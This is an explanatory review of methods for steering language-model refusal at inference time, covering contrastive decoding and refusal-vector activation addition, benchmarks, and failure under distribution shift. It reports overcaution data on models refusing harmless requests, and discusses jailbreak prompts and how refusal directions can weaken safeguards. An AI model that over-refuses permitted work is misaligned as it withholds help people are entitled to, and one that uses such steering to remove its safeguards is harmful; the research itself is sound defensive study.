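# Steering refusal at inference time: methods, failures under distribution shift, and comparison with training

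## How models come to refuse, and where that can be changed without retraining

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for a violent crime, but this training tends to make the models refuse some harmless requests too, which researchers call over-refusal. Inference-time steering methods intervene while a model is generating text to change how often it refuses. They don't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

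A model should refuse to explain how to kill a person, but it should tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, known as pseudo-harmful prompts, and 200 harmful counterparts. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, tested with its original system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes the user's text), fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with an explicitly safe setting, such as a video game, even though its responses mostly acknowledged the setting.

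Their explanation is lexical overfitting. If words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful examples during safety training, a model can learn to react to the word rather than to the whole sentence. They could not check this directly, because Meta had not published the training data.

Later evidence partly supports the explanation. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that a model refused and replaced a single word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight open models, while replacing an inert word changed it by at most 2 points. They also appended highly charged words, such as sexual terms and slurs, to harmless prompts that one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, almost never refused. Refusal was 37 points higher than when they appended neutral words. This result is harder to interpret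 because the model nearly always treated the added word as part of the request, which arguably meant the request was no longer harmless. The smallest drops in the synonym test also show that, in some models, one word accounts for very little of the over-refusal.

Developers can train models to refuse in several ways. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on answers preceded by written reasoning, and training on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

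### One step of generation

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software cuts the prompt into tokens and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vector at a position, computes something from it and from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the result back. This running sum is the residual stream, and the values in it are among the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

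$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. A decoding rule picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The software appends that token to the text and the cycle starts again.

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, report the probabilities Qwen3-8B assigned to the first token of its response to a harmless question about killing in a video game. They were 60.80% for "I", 20.69% for "As", 16.11% for "It", 0.87% for "Kill" and 0.41% for "Sure". The model began with "I" and refused. "I" was about 148 times as probable as "Sure", which by the softmax formula is a gap of about 5 between their logits. An opening that leads to an answer was therefore possible but unlikely. The first token has a large effect because every later token depends on it, so a response that opens with "Sure" is more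 likely to go on and answer.

There are two places in this cycle where an intervention can act:

prompt → layers and residual stream **(edit the activations here)** → logits and probabilities **(edit the token probabilities here)** → next token

An edit to the activations changes the residual stream at some layer, and the remaining layers work from the changed version. The edit usually adds a fixed steering vector, scaled by a strength α. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how activations differ between requests that a model refuses and closely matched requests that it answers, both for safety refusals and for refusals where the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The two differences pointed largely the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement (1 would mean the same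 direction). When they passed the shared part through the output step of a Llama-3-8B model they had tuned to refuse, it favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes", "sure" and "certainly". An edit meant to reduce over-refusal may therefore also change how readily a model admits that it does not know something.

Editing the token probabilities changes the model's output scores without changing its layers. Contrastive decoding, for example, compares the model's next-token distributions under two prompts and amplifies or reduces the difference between them. This requires access to the output scores but no knowledge of the architecture. Editing activations requires access to the model's internals, and Goyal and Daumé (2026) point out in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that people outside the company that runs a closed model can only prompt it.

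Prompting also changes refusal at inference time, but imprecisely. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt, full refusals of harmless questions fell from 38% to 14%. When they added a safety prompt to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, full refusals rose from 23.5% to 87.5% for harmful questions and from 0.8% to 9.6% for harmless ones. The prompted Mistral model declined to justify discrimination against some groups but readily justified it against others.

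### Why people want to avoid retraining

A steering vector takes much less data, computing time and checking than retraining. Goyal and Daumé computed theirs from 256 training examples and used another 100 to choose the settings. Steering doesn't change the weights, so an operator can undo it by no longer adding the vector. They could also run one copy of a model at different steering strengths for different products, such as a children's tutor and a tool for security researchers, which have different safety requirements.

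The strength of steering can be adjusted in practice. Zhang and colleagues extracted a direction linked to refusal from each of their eight models and added it at different strengths. At their standard strength, refusal rose in every model, and at half that strength it always rose by less. However, the rise at the same nominal strength ranged from 4 to 39 percentage points across models, so a setting that works for one model cannot simply be copied to another.

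Anyone who can edit the activations of an open model can also use steering to weaken its safeguards, so Goyal and Daumé withheld their exact intervention settings. The evidence also comes mostly from fairly small open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Goyal and Daumé stopped at 8 billion because they lacked computing power, and Qi and colleagues write that it remains unclear how their method behaves at 70 billion parameters or more.

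### What to measure

Papers on refusal often report three rates. The refusal rate on harmful prompts should be high, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, should be low. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. Researchers often measure it on jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to stop the model from refusing.

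A model can fail to refuse and still give a vague, useless answer, so counting refusals alone doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. Goyal and Daumé therefore report both a compliance rate (the share of responses without refusal wording) and a harm score from Llama Guard 2, a separate model trained to detect harmful content.

No single rate says much on its own. A model that refuses everything has a perfect record on harmful prompts, and a model that refuses nothing has a perfect record on harmless ones. Real models come surprisingly close to these extremes. Son and colleagues tested several versions of Llama-3-8B on XSTest:

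| Version | Harmful prompts refused (of 200) | Harmless prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 66 |
| Tuned on knowledge refusals, then on safety | 200 | 38 |
| Tuned on safety, then on knowledge refusals | 200 | 187 |

The three versions seem equally good if judged only on the harmful prompts. The two tuned versions were trained on the same data in opposite order. Judging only on harmless prompts can also mislead. The Mistral model without a safety prompt fully refused only 2 of the 250 harmless questions, but it also fully refused only 47 of the 200 harmful ones.

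Models that reject more harmful prompts also tend to reject more harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two rates. An intervention that lowers both rates has made the model more permissive, which its operator may or may not want, but has not made it better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. How much over-refusal to accept is a separate judgement, and Röttger and colleagues think some is reasonable if it makes a model significantly safer.

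### The test sets

Nine test sets come up repeatedly.

| Test set | What it contains or tests |
|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 handwritten harmless questions and 200 harmful counterparts |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 machine-written harmless prompts, about 1,000 of them in a hard subset, plus 600 harmful ones |
| PHTest | 3,260 machine-written pseudo-harmful prompts |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests, which researchers use plain or with jailbreak text added |
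| WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks derived from the tactics of users |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests, used as a check on safety |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests sorted by type of harm |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems |

MMLU and GSM8K have nothing to do with refusal. Researchers include them to see whether an intervention has damaged the model's other abilities.

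Researchers generate pseudo-harmful prompts by machine because writing them by hand is slow. *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed one method, giving "how to kill a mosquito" as an example of such a prompt. The resulting set, PHTest, has 3,260 prompts according to *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024). For OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues had a lightly moderated model write harmful prompts and rewrite each into five milder ones. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that just under 2% of the prompts that pass such a vote are still harmful, so a perfectly behaved model would refuse a few of them.

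The over-refusal rate depends heavily on the test set. In tests by Qi and colleagues, an unmodified Llama-3-8B refused 5.2% of the harmless XSTest questions and 67.2% of the OR-Bench prompts they used. Cui and colleagues built the hard subset of OR-Bench from prompts that several leading models had already refused, so a high rate on it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users are refused. XSTest, by contrast, had become too easy for strong models by 2024, and Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of its harmless questions properly.

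### Who decides that a response is a refusal

All of these rates depend on judging whether each response is a refusal. Röttger and colleagues judged responses by hand, with two annotations per prompt, and distinguished full refusals from partial ones, in which the model refuses and then answers anyway. Reading responses is slow, so many researchers search for stock phrases instead. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) lists 22 of them as a quick signal, including "sorry", "i cannot", "illegal" and "harmful", and counts a response as a refusal if any of them appears anywhere in it. This rule misclassifies a helpful answer as a refusal if, for example, it warns the reader that a shortcut is illegal.

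Keyword matching can also miss many refusals. For the Mistral model with a safety prompt, the annotators found 175 full and 18 partial refusals in response to the 200 harmful questions. Matching on opening phrases found 134, so it missed at least 41 full refusals. The method can also count other replies as refusals, as it did when GPT-4 began a reply about a dead hamster by saying sorry for the loss.

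Cui and colleagues report much better agreement between keyword matching and GPT-4's verdicts. On sampled data, keyword matching came within 2.4% of GPT-4 for GPT-3.5-turbo's responses and within 1.2% for Llama-3-70B's. The discrepancy probably arises because some models refuse in standard phrases and others do not. Keyword matching is a particular problem for steering, which can change a model's phrasing, because an intervention that makes "sorry" less probable could lower the keyword count while the model keeps refusing in other words.

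A second model can judge refusals without a fixed phrase list, but it makes errors of its own. Annotators found that Llama 2 with its system prompt refused all 200 harmful questions at least partly, but GPT-4 as judge recognised only 85% of these refusals. GPT-4 also declined to classify 11 especially harmful responses from the unprompted Mistral model. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) describes the same difficulty and combines phrase matching with human review. Qi and colleagues use WildGuard, a model built for safety evaluation, because the models they compare differ too much in vocabulary for a single phrase list to work.

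### Three mismatches behind "distribution shift"

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to build a method and the inputs it is later applied to. In work on steering, the term covers three separate problems, and solving one does not necessarily help with the others.

New prompts may differ from the extraction set, the examples used to compute the steering vector. Goyal and Daumé's extraction set contained pseudo-harmful prompts from PHTest, plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench and ordinary harmless instructions. They tested the steered models on harmful requests with jailbreak text in front, a kind of prompt the extraction set did not contain. A direction that separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones may fail to do so when the harmful requests are disguised.

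Even a measurement along a fixed direction can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Zhang and colleagues ranked 71,583 words by how far each one, when added to a prompt, pushed Qwen3.5-4B's activations towards refusal. The rankings from two halves of one prompt set had a correlation of 0.95, but the correlation was only 0.32 between rankings from prompts that the model over-refused and prompts that it answered without trouble.

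A mismatch can also arise inside the model, even on familiar prompts. The later layers learned to process the activations that the earlier layers produce. Adding a vector at high strength can create combinations of activations that never occurred in training, so the output may not be sensible. Adding a random vector of the same length helps check whether a steering vector works through its direction or through general disturbance. When Zhang and colleagues did this, refusal rose by no more than 2 percentage points, so the effect of their own vector came from its direction. This check covers only refusal, and damage to other abilities needs separate tests.

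A vector computed from single questions may also be applied to a model that holds long conversations, writes out its reasoning before answering, or takes images as input. Written reasoning puts many tokens between the prompt and the answer, and an image produces activations that no text-only extraction set contains. Evidence on these settings is limited. XSTest consists of single English sentences, and Son and colleagues leave conversations of several turns to future work. Qi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both switched off written reasoning in the Qwen models they tested.

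## Adjusting token probabilities: from SafeDecoding to AdaCD

Researchers first used contrastive decoding to improve text quality, by comparing the next-token distributions of a large model and a small one and making the small model's typical mistakes less likely. To change refusal, they compare a model's normal distribution with that of a version that is more or less likely to refuse. The two differ most on tokens such as "Sorry" and "Sure". Adding this refusal difference makes the model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely.

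### Adding refusal for every query

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed *SafeDecoding* to protect models against jailbreak prompts. They noticed that when a jailbreak succeeds, openings such as "I" and "Sorry" are usually still among the model's likelier first tokens, but rank below "Sure". To move the refusals back to the top, they fine-tuned a copy of the model, which they call the expert, on examples of refusal. They collected these examples by giving the original model 36 harmful requests and using GPT-4 to keep only the responses that refused. SafeDecoding therefore needs a little training, but it leaves the original model's weights unchanged.

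SafeDecoding acts only on the first two tokens of a response. It collects the tokens that rank highly in both models, going down the two lists until they share at least five, and scores each shared token $x$ like this:

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the original model's probability, $p'$ is the expert's, and α is 3. Suppose a jailbreak leads the original model to give "Sure" 90% and "I" 5%, while the expert gives them 10% and 80%. "Sure" then scores 0.90 − 2.40 = −1.50 and "I" scores 0.05 + 2.25 = 2.30, so the response opens with "I".

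This worked well against known attacks. On Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training, six jailbreak methods succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time without the defence and between 0% and 9% with it. GPT-4 also rated the responses as much less harmful. On MT-bench, which consists of ordinary instructions, the model's score fell only from 6.70 to 6.63 out of 10. However, ordinary instructions rarely look harmful, so this result is weak evidence about over-refusal. Xu and colleagues also report that in 31 of 250 responses the model refused at first and then complied.

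Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, used a single model. They ran it twice for every token, once with a normal safety prompt and once with a "reverse" prompt with instructions to be harmful, and subtracted a multiple of the second set of logits from the first. Qi and colleagues class ROSE with SafeDecoding as a method that adds refusal for every query, but ROSE does this only indirectly, by making harmful continuations less likely. The model may then produce a refusal or something else.

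The reverse prompt accounts for only part of the effect. On CValues, a set of safety questions with fixed answers, ROSE raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model from 68.8% to 72.5%. Contrasting the safety prompt with no system prompt gave 71.4%. On a second set, SafetyBench, the contrast with no prompt lowered accuracy in both Chinese and English, while the reverse prompt raised it slightly in both. Zhong and colleagues also put one widely used jailbreak prompt in front of harmful requests to two safety-tuned models, and ChatGPT, acting as judge, preferred the responses produced with ROSE. This result is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well ROSE works against other jailbreak prompts.

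### Subtracting refusal for every query

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, used the same idea to reduce over-refusal. Their method, SelfCD, runs a model with and without a system prompt that emphasises safety, and subtracts the difference:

$$z = z_{\text{safe}} - \alpha\,(z_{\text{safe}} - z_{\text{none}})$$

The $z$ terms are the output scores with the safety prompt and without it. If α is 1, the safety prompt cancels out and the model behaves as if it had none. The published refusal rates confirm this. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 38.0% of XSTest's harmless questions both at α = 1 and with no system prompt. At the α of 2.5 that Shi and colleagues recommend, SelfCD exaggerates the change that comes from removing the safety prompt.

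SelfCD lowered Llama 2's refusals of harmless questions from 54.4% with the safety prompt to 10.0%. Across eight models, the average fell from 37.2% to 4.8%. The average also fell from 29.6% to 6.7% on OKTest, a set that Shi and colleagues built with GPT-4 and that contains 300 harmless questions with harmful-sounding words. Subtracting more did not always help, as Llama 2's refusal rate rose again to 17.2% at α = 3.

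To check safety, Shi and colleagues compared responses to harmful prompts with and without SelfCD and found them nearly equal, but they reported win rates rather than refusal rates. Qi and colleagues later found that SelfCD lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on malicious queries from 99.28% to 91.51% on average, and from 99% to 85% on JailbreakBench.

### Why a fixed sign forces a trade-off

Let $L$ be the logit of a refusal opening minus the logit of an opening that leads to an answer. The refusal opening is more likely when $L$ is above zero. A prompt or expert that encourages refusal raises $L$ by some amount $d$. A method with a fixed sign either adds $\alpha d$ to $L$ for every query or always subtracts it. Since $d$ is usually positive for both harmful and harmless queries, the method raises refusal for both or lowers it for both.

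Whether subtracting refusal makes the model answer a harmful request depends on the starting value of $L$. A blunt request for a bomb recipe may have such a high $L$ that it stays well above zero after subtraction. A disguised request may start just above zero, so the same subtraction can turn a refusal into an answer. Tests with blunt requests will therefore tend to underestimate how often subtraction makes the model answer harmful requests.

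Xu and colleagues defend always adding the difference between the expert and the original model by arguing that both will answer a harmless query, so the difference will be small and change little. This is plausible for clearly harmless questions, but less so for pseudo-harmful prompts, because an expert trained only on refusals is likely to refuse those too. SSD, a later method that also pairs a model with a trained expert, illustrates the risk. In tests by Qi and colleagues, it raised Llama 3's average over-refusal from 32.57% to 71.97%.

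### How AdaCD decides whether to add or subtract

AdaCD, short for adaptive contrastive decoding, makes this choice separately at each token. It needs no training. For each of the first ten tokens of a response, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the user's query alone, and again with the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!". Call the two sets of probabilities $p$ and $p^*$.
2. Subtract the first set of logits from the second and apply the softmax function. The result, Δ, is the refusal difference.
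3. Take the top token under the refusal prompt and find its rank in the list for the query alone. The agreement ratio is 1 divided by that rank, and it must be at least 0.9.
4. Compare confidence. The highest probability in $p$ must be at least 0.9 times the highest probability in $p^*$.
5. If both tests pass, add the refusal difference. Otherwise, subtract it. The score of each token is $p^* \pm 4.5\,\Delta$.
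6. Choose the highest-scoring token, ignoring any token whose probability in $p$ is less than 1% of the top token's.

From the eleventh token onwards, the model generates text normally.

The agreement ratio can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so a threshold of 0.9, or any other above 0.5, just checks whether the two top tokens are the same. Qi and colleagues use the same threshold for the agreement and confidence tests, so when they compared 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, only the confidence test changed.

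The two tests are based on the idea that a model will firmly refuse a harmful request whether or not a prompt tells it to refuse. When it over-refuses, its refusal is weaker, and the refusal prompt makes a visible difference. A blunter prompt helps expose this difference. When Qi and colleagues built Δ from a prompt that put helpfulness before safety, Qwen3-8B's average over-refusal was 13.20%. It was 9.63% with a prompt that put safety first and 7.89% with "Please refuse to answer me!"

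### A worked example

The earlier example, in which Qwen3-8B refused a question about killing in the video game Call of Duty, shows how the steps work together. The model's most likely first token was "I", at 60.80%. Qi and colleagues don't give the probabilities under the refusal prompt, so we'll assume that "I" comes first there too, at 95%.

The top tokens match, so the agreement test passes. The confidence test compares 0.608 with 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and fails, so AdaCD subtracts the refusal difference. The exact value of the assumed 0.95 matters little, because the test would fail for any value above about 0.676. The 1% rule then removes every token below 0.608%, including "Sure" (0.41%) but not "Kill" (0.87%).

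Δ is proportional to $p^*/p$, the factor by which the refusal prompt raised each token's probability, which helps explain why "Kill" wins. The remaining probabilities in the table are invented but plausible, and Δ is calculated over only the four surviving tokens.

| Token | Query alone | With refusal prompt (assumed) | Δ | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 60.80% | 95% | 0.877 | −3.00 |
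| "As" | 20.69% | 3% | 0.081 | −0.34 |
| "It" | 16.11% | 1% | 0.035 | −0.15 |
| "Kill" | 0.87% | 0.01% | 0.006 | −0.03 |

"Kill" has the highest score because the refusal prompt suppressed it most. This fits the published response, which opens with "Killing" and then explains the game.

The calculation depends on limiting Δ to the surviving tokens. If Δ were spread over the model's whole vocabulary, the share for "I" would probably be far too small to overcome its 95% lead. The published formula doesn't specify whether Δ is limited this way. Qi and colleagues' figures for this example, 90.27% for "Kill" and 9.71% for "Sure" after subtraction, don't quite follow their formula, since the 1% rule should have excluded "Sure". They also describe these figures as a change to the original distribution, but the formula starts from the refusal-prompted one. The figures probably come from a simplified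 calculation.

### What AdaCD achieved

Qi and colleagues tested AdaCD on the open models Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They measured over-refusal on OR-Bench, OKTest and the harmless XSTest questions. To measure safety, they used JailbreakBench, the harmful XSTest questions and AdvBench, another set of malicious instructions. They used WildGuard to classify the responses. They also ran four other approaches on the same prompts: SelfCD, SSD, a system prompt written to reduce over-refusal, and "Surgical", which removes a refusal vector from the model's activations. The table gives each approach's average refusal rate over the three over-refusal sets and over the three safety sets.

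| Method | Llama 3, harmless | Llama 3, malicious | Gemma 2, harmless | Gemma 2, malicious | Qwen3, harmless | Qwen3, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.57% | 99.28% | 41.21% | 99.71% | 14.77% | 99.44% |
| System prompt | 46.36% | 98.69% | 39.87% | 99.24% | 22.69% | 99.47% |
| SSD | 71.97% | 99.94% | 40.90% | 99.94% | 16.17% | 99.83% |
| Surgical | 21.75% | 96.32% | 34.86% | 97.21% | 10.80% | 98.00% |
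| SelfCD | 19.94% | 91.51% | 36.45% | 94.54% | 8.67% | 93.38% |
| AdaCD | 16.62% | 99.10% | 32.98% | 99.87% | 7.89% | 99.68% |

AdaCD had the lowest average over-refusal on every model and, unlike SelfCD and Surgical, barely reduced refusals of malicious queries. SSD refused slightly more malicious queries but reduced over-refusal little or not at all. The comparison with SSD is less reliable for Gemma 2 and Qwen3, because no ready-made SSD experts existed for those models and Qi and colleagues had to train their own.

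The averages combine test sets with very different results. On Llama 3, AdaCD cut the refusal rate from 67.17% to 30.93% on OR-Bench, but only from 25.33% to 17.33% on OKTest. Gemma 2 with AdaCD still refused 62.55% of the OR-Bench prompts, slightly more than the 60.50% it refused with Surgical.

According to its abstract, AdaCD raised refusal of malicious queries by an average of 0.13 percentage points, but the main results give only 0.07. One gets 0.13 by using the appendix's baseline for Llama 3, 99.12%, instead of the 99.28% in the main results. The two baselines differ only on the harmful XSTest questions, where the refusal rate is 99.5% in the appendix and 100% in the main results, a difference of one response out of 200. Either gain is too small to count as an improvement in safety. On AdvBench, refusals fell slightly for two of the models, from 98.85% to 97.31% for Llama 3 and from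 99.81% to 99.04% for Qwen3.

To check whether switching matters, Qi and colleagues also forced AdaCD to use one sign throughout. Averaged over the three models:

| Version | Harmless refused | Malicious refused |
|---|---|---|
| Always add | 48.04% | 99.85% |
| Always subtract | 14.83% | 97.48% |
| Switch (AdaCD) | 19.16% | 99.55% |

This is good evidence for switching, which recovers most of the safety lost by always subtracting and keeps most of the reduction in over-refusal. But even with constant subtraction, the models still refused 97.48% of the malicious queries. Most of these queries are apparently so blatant that the models refuse them under almost any setting, so they are not a demanding test of safety.

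Much of the reduction in over-refusal on OR-Bench comes from the confidence test. With the agreement test alone, Llama 3 refused 64.97% of the prompts, barely below the unmodified model's 67.17%, and the other two models showed the same pattern. The two top tokens are presumably the same on most of these prompts, as in the Call of Duty example, so only the gap in confidence reveals an over-refusal. On XSTest, however, dropping the agreement test did more harm than dropping the confidence test.

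AdaCD also added only 2% to 5% to the average time per token, while SelfCD roughly doubled it. With AdaCD, GPT-4's ratings of answers to ordinary queries rose from 4.43 to 4.49 out of 5, but the scores varied by more than that, so we can safely conclude only that AdaCD did no visible harm.

### What unfamiliar inputs could break

AdaCD computes its refusal difference afresh for every query, so it has no extraction set. It can still fail under distribution shift because its rules and settings suit a particular pattern of refusal. Qi and colleagues report no tests on jailbreak prompts or in languages other than English, so most of what follows is inference from how the method works.

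Jailbreaks are the most serious concern. Suppose the unmodified model starts its response to a disguised request with "Sure", but starts with "I" when given the refusal prompt. Because the top tokens differ, AdaCD subtracts refusal, whereas SafeDecoding would add it. Qi and colleagues treat such a disagreement as a sign of over-refusal and Xu and colleagues treat it as a sign of an attack, but the two distributions alone are not enough to tell which it is.

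AdaCD may not always make matters worse in such cases. When asked for ways to execute a person, one of the harmful XSTest questions, the unmodified Qwen3 listed methods, but with AdaCD it offered to discuss law and ethics instead. AdaCD's scores start from the refusal-prompted probabilities, so a refusal can sometimes survive the subtraction, which may explain this result. One example is far too little to predict how AdaCD would perform against a determined attacker.

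The wording of refusals can also cause both tests to fail. If a model normally refuses with "I" but answers the refusal prompt with "Sorry", the top tokens differ even though both responses are refusals. A model that splits its probability evenly between two ways of refusing will appear uncertain, although it is nearly certain to refuse. In either case, AdaCD would subtract refusal from a response that should remain a refusal. Other languages could make these mismatches more common. Qi and colleagues found many Chinese refusal words in the difference they extracted from Qwen3, and a Chinese top token could never match an English one.

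The thresholds are also fixed. Qi and colleagues chose 0.9 for the two tests and 4.5 for the strength after comparing several values on Llama 3, then used them for all three models. They suggest that future work could adapt these numbers to each query. How confident a model is in its first token varies between models and kinds of text, so there is no particular reason to expect 0.9 to be right everywhere. Without the 1% rule, the models often produced garbled text, such as "Airort delays K" in reply to a question about killing time at an airport.

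AdaCD stops after ten tokens, so it cannot correct a refusal that comes later in an answer. In the tests, applying it to the whole response lowered average over-refusal only from 16.62% to 16.27% on Llama 3 and from 7.89% to 6.87% on Qwen3. Late refusals might be more common in long answers that begin helpfully and then reach a sensitive step.

Written reasoning poses a related problem. With Qwen3's reasoning switched on, the first ten tokens would be part of the reasoning, not the answer. AdaCD would then change the start of the reasoning, which could still lead to a refusal several hundred tokens later. An operator could apply AdaCD after the reasoning ends, but by then the reasoning may already have determined whether the model refuses. Qi and colleagues tested neither arrangement.

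### Contrastive decoding with images

*Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to models that take images. A question about practising a golf swing, for example, may be safe to answer if the image shows a lawn but not if it shows a crowded office. The method, SafeCoDe, runs the model on the real image and on a copy blurred by random noise, then subtracts the second result from the first to bring out tokens that depend on what the image shows. A separate judge model uses the image and the question to classify answering as safe or unsafe. For roughly the first five tokens, SafeCoDe raises the scores of a fixed list of refusal tokens if answering is classified as unsafe and lowers them if it is classified as safe.

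With GPT-4o as judge, SafeCoDe cut the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's refusals of harmless image questions from 23.67% to 6.33%. In conversations where the image made a request unsafe, the share of correct responses rose from 12.77% to 36.96%, so most responses were still wrong. The method did better against deliberate attacks. On FigStep, which hides harmful requests in pictures of text, attacks on the LLaVA model succeeded only 0.4% of the time. SafeCoDe avoids AdaCD's reliance on the model's own confidence, but it depends on the judge. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model, refusals of harmless questions rose to 14.83% and most of the gain on unsafe images disappeared.

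## Adding a refusal vector: wanted and unwanted refusals rise together

Activation addition adds a fixed vector to the residual stream as the layers process the text, rather than adjusting output scores. The best-known work on refusal is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024). According to *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026), Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction in a model's activations can represent refusal, and that pushing the activations along it makes the model refuse harmless prompts. The same direction can also be used to weaken refusal.

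An operator could add a refusal vector to make a model refuse harmful requests more often. But the vector is the same for every prompt, so it pushes the model just as strongly toward refusing harmless requests. Contrastive decoding has the same effect when it always adds refusal.

### Computing and adding the vector

The usual way to find the direction is called difference-in-means. It needs a group of harmful prompts and a group of harmless ones. Researchers run the model on every prompt, record the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful average:

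$$v = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q \in B} h(q)$$

$H$ is the harmful group, $B$ is the harmless group, and $h(p)$ is the activation for prompt $p$. Averaging cancels most of what is peculiar to single prompts and leaves what differs between the groups. During generation, the software multiplies the vector by a strength α and adds it to the current activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

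This example uses invented numbers and three dimensions instead of several thousand. Suppose two harmful prompts have the activations (4, 1, 7) and (6, 3, 5), which average (5, 2, 6). Two harmless prompts have (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2), which average (2, 2, 2). The difference is (3, 0, 4). Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a vector of length 1, (0.6, 0, 0.8).

To score an activation, we multiply its entries by the matching entries of this vector and add the results. The score measures how far the activation lies along the vector. For example, an activation of (2, 1, 3) scores 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. Adding the vector at strength α raises every score by α. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score is above 6.

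| New prompt | Activation | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | (2, 1, 3) | 3.6 | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| Disguised harmful request | (4, 2, 4) | 5.6 | **6.6** | 10.6 |
| Pseudo-harmful question | (3, 1, 5) | 5.8 | **6.8** | 10.8 |

Without steering, the model answers all three prompts. At α = 1 it refuses the disguised request, as intended, but also the pseudo-harmful question. At α = 5 it refuses all three. No strength makes it refuse the disguised request and still answer the pseudo-harmful question, because adding the same amount to every score has the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold and never changes the order of the scores. This is only a rough picture, since real models have no single threshold and their later layers can respond to the same added vector differently depending on the prompt.

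### Choosing the layer, the position and the strength

Early layers do not yet represent what a prompt is asking for, and a vector added in the last layers has little processing left to influence. Researchers therefore usually try several layers and keep the one that works best on a separate set of prompts. Cheng and colleagues computed vectors from 128 prompts per group and used 32 more per group for validation. Their best layers were near the middle of each network: layer 15 for Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 for Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 for Qwen3 8B.

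The token position matters because chat software wraps the user's text in a template. The template's last few tokens come just before the response, when the model has already processed the whole request. Cheng and colleagues got their best vectors from the last token for Gemma, the fourth from last for Llama and the eighth from last for Qwen. They read the activations at that one position but added the vector at every token of the prompt and the response.

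The strength α has no common scale. Some researchers keep the vector's original length and others first shrink it to length 1, which changes what a given α means. The α used also varies by model. With vectors of length 1, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports results at an α of 2.5 for Llama-3-8B, 15 for Qwen-7B-Chat and 100 for Gemma-2-9B. These values probably differ because activations are much larger in some models than in others.

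A strong enough refusal vector makes a model refuse almost every request, including harmless ones. When Cheng and colleagues steered their three models towards refusal, each model answered between 0 and 3 of 100 ordinary harmless instructions.

### Eleven directions on one test

Joad and colleagues asked whether different kinds of refusal have different directions, and whether some are more selective. For each of three models, they computed eleven vectors, each from 32 prompts that the model should not simply answer and 32 harmless ones. Six of the eleven groups of prompts concern safety or content rules, such as hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice. Four contain requests that a model should decline for other reasons, because they treat it as a person, need abilities it lacks, are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last group comes from XSTest.

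Thirty-two prompts were enough to produce stable vectors. When Joad and colleagues drew new sets of 32 from the same category, the resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Using up to 128 prompts changed Gemma's refusal rates by no more than 4 percentage points.

The test set for all eleven vectors had the same 200 prompts, sorted by what the unsteered model did: 50 harmful prompts it refused, 50 harmful prompts it answered, 50 harmless prompts it refused and 50 harmless prompts it answered. The refusal rate on harmful prompts and the over-refusal rate therefore both start at 50%. This leaves room for both rates to rise or fall, but they don't show how often the model would refuse in ordinary use.

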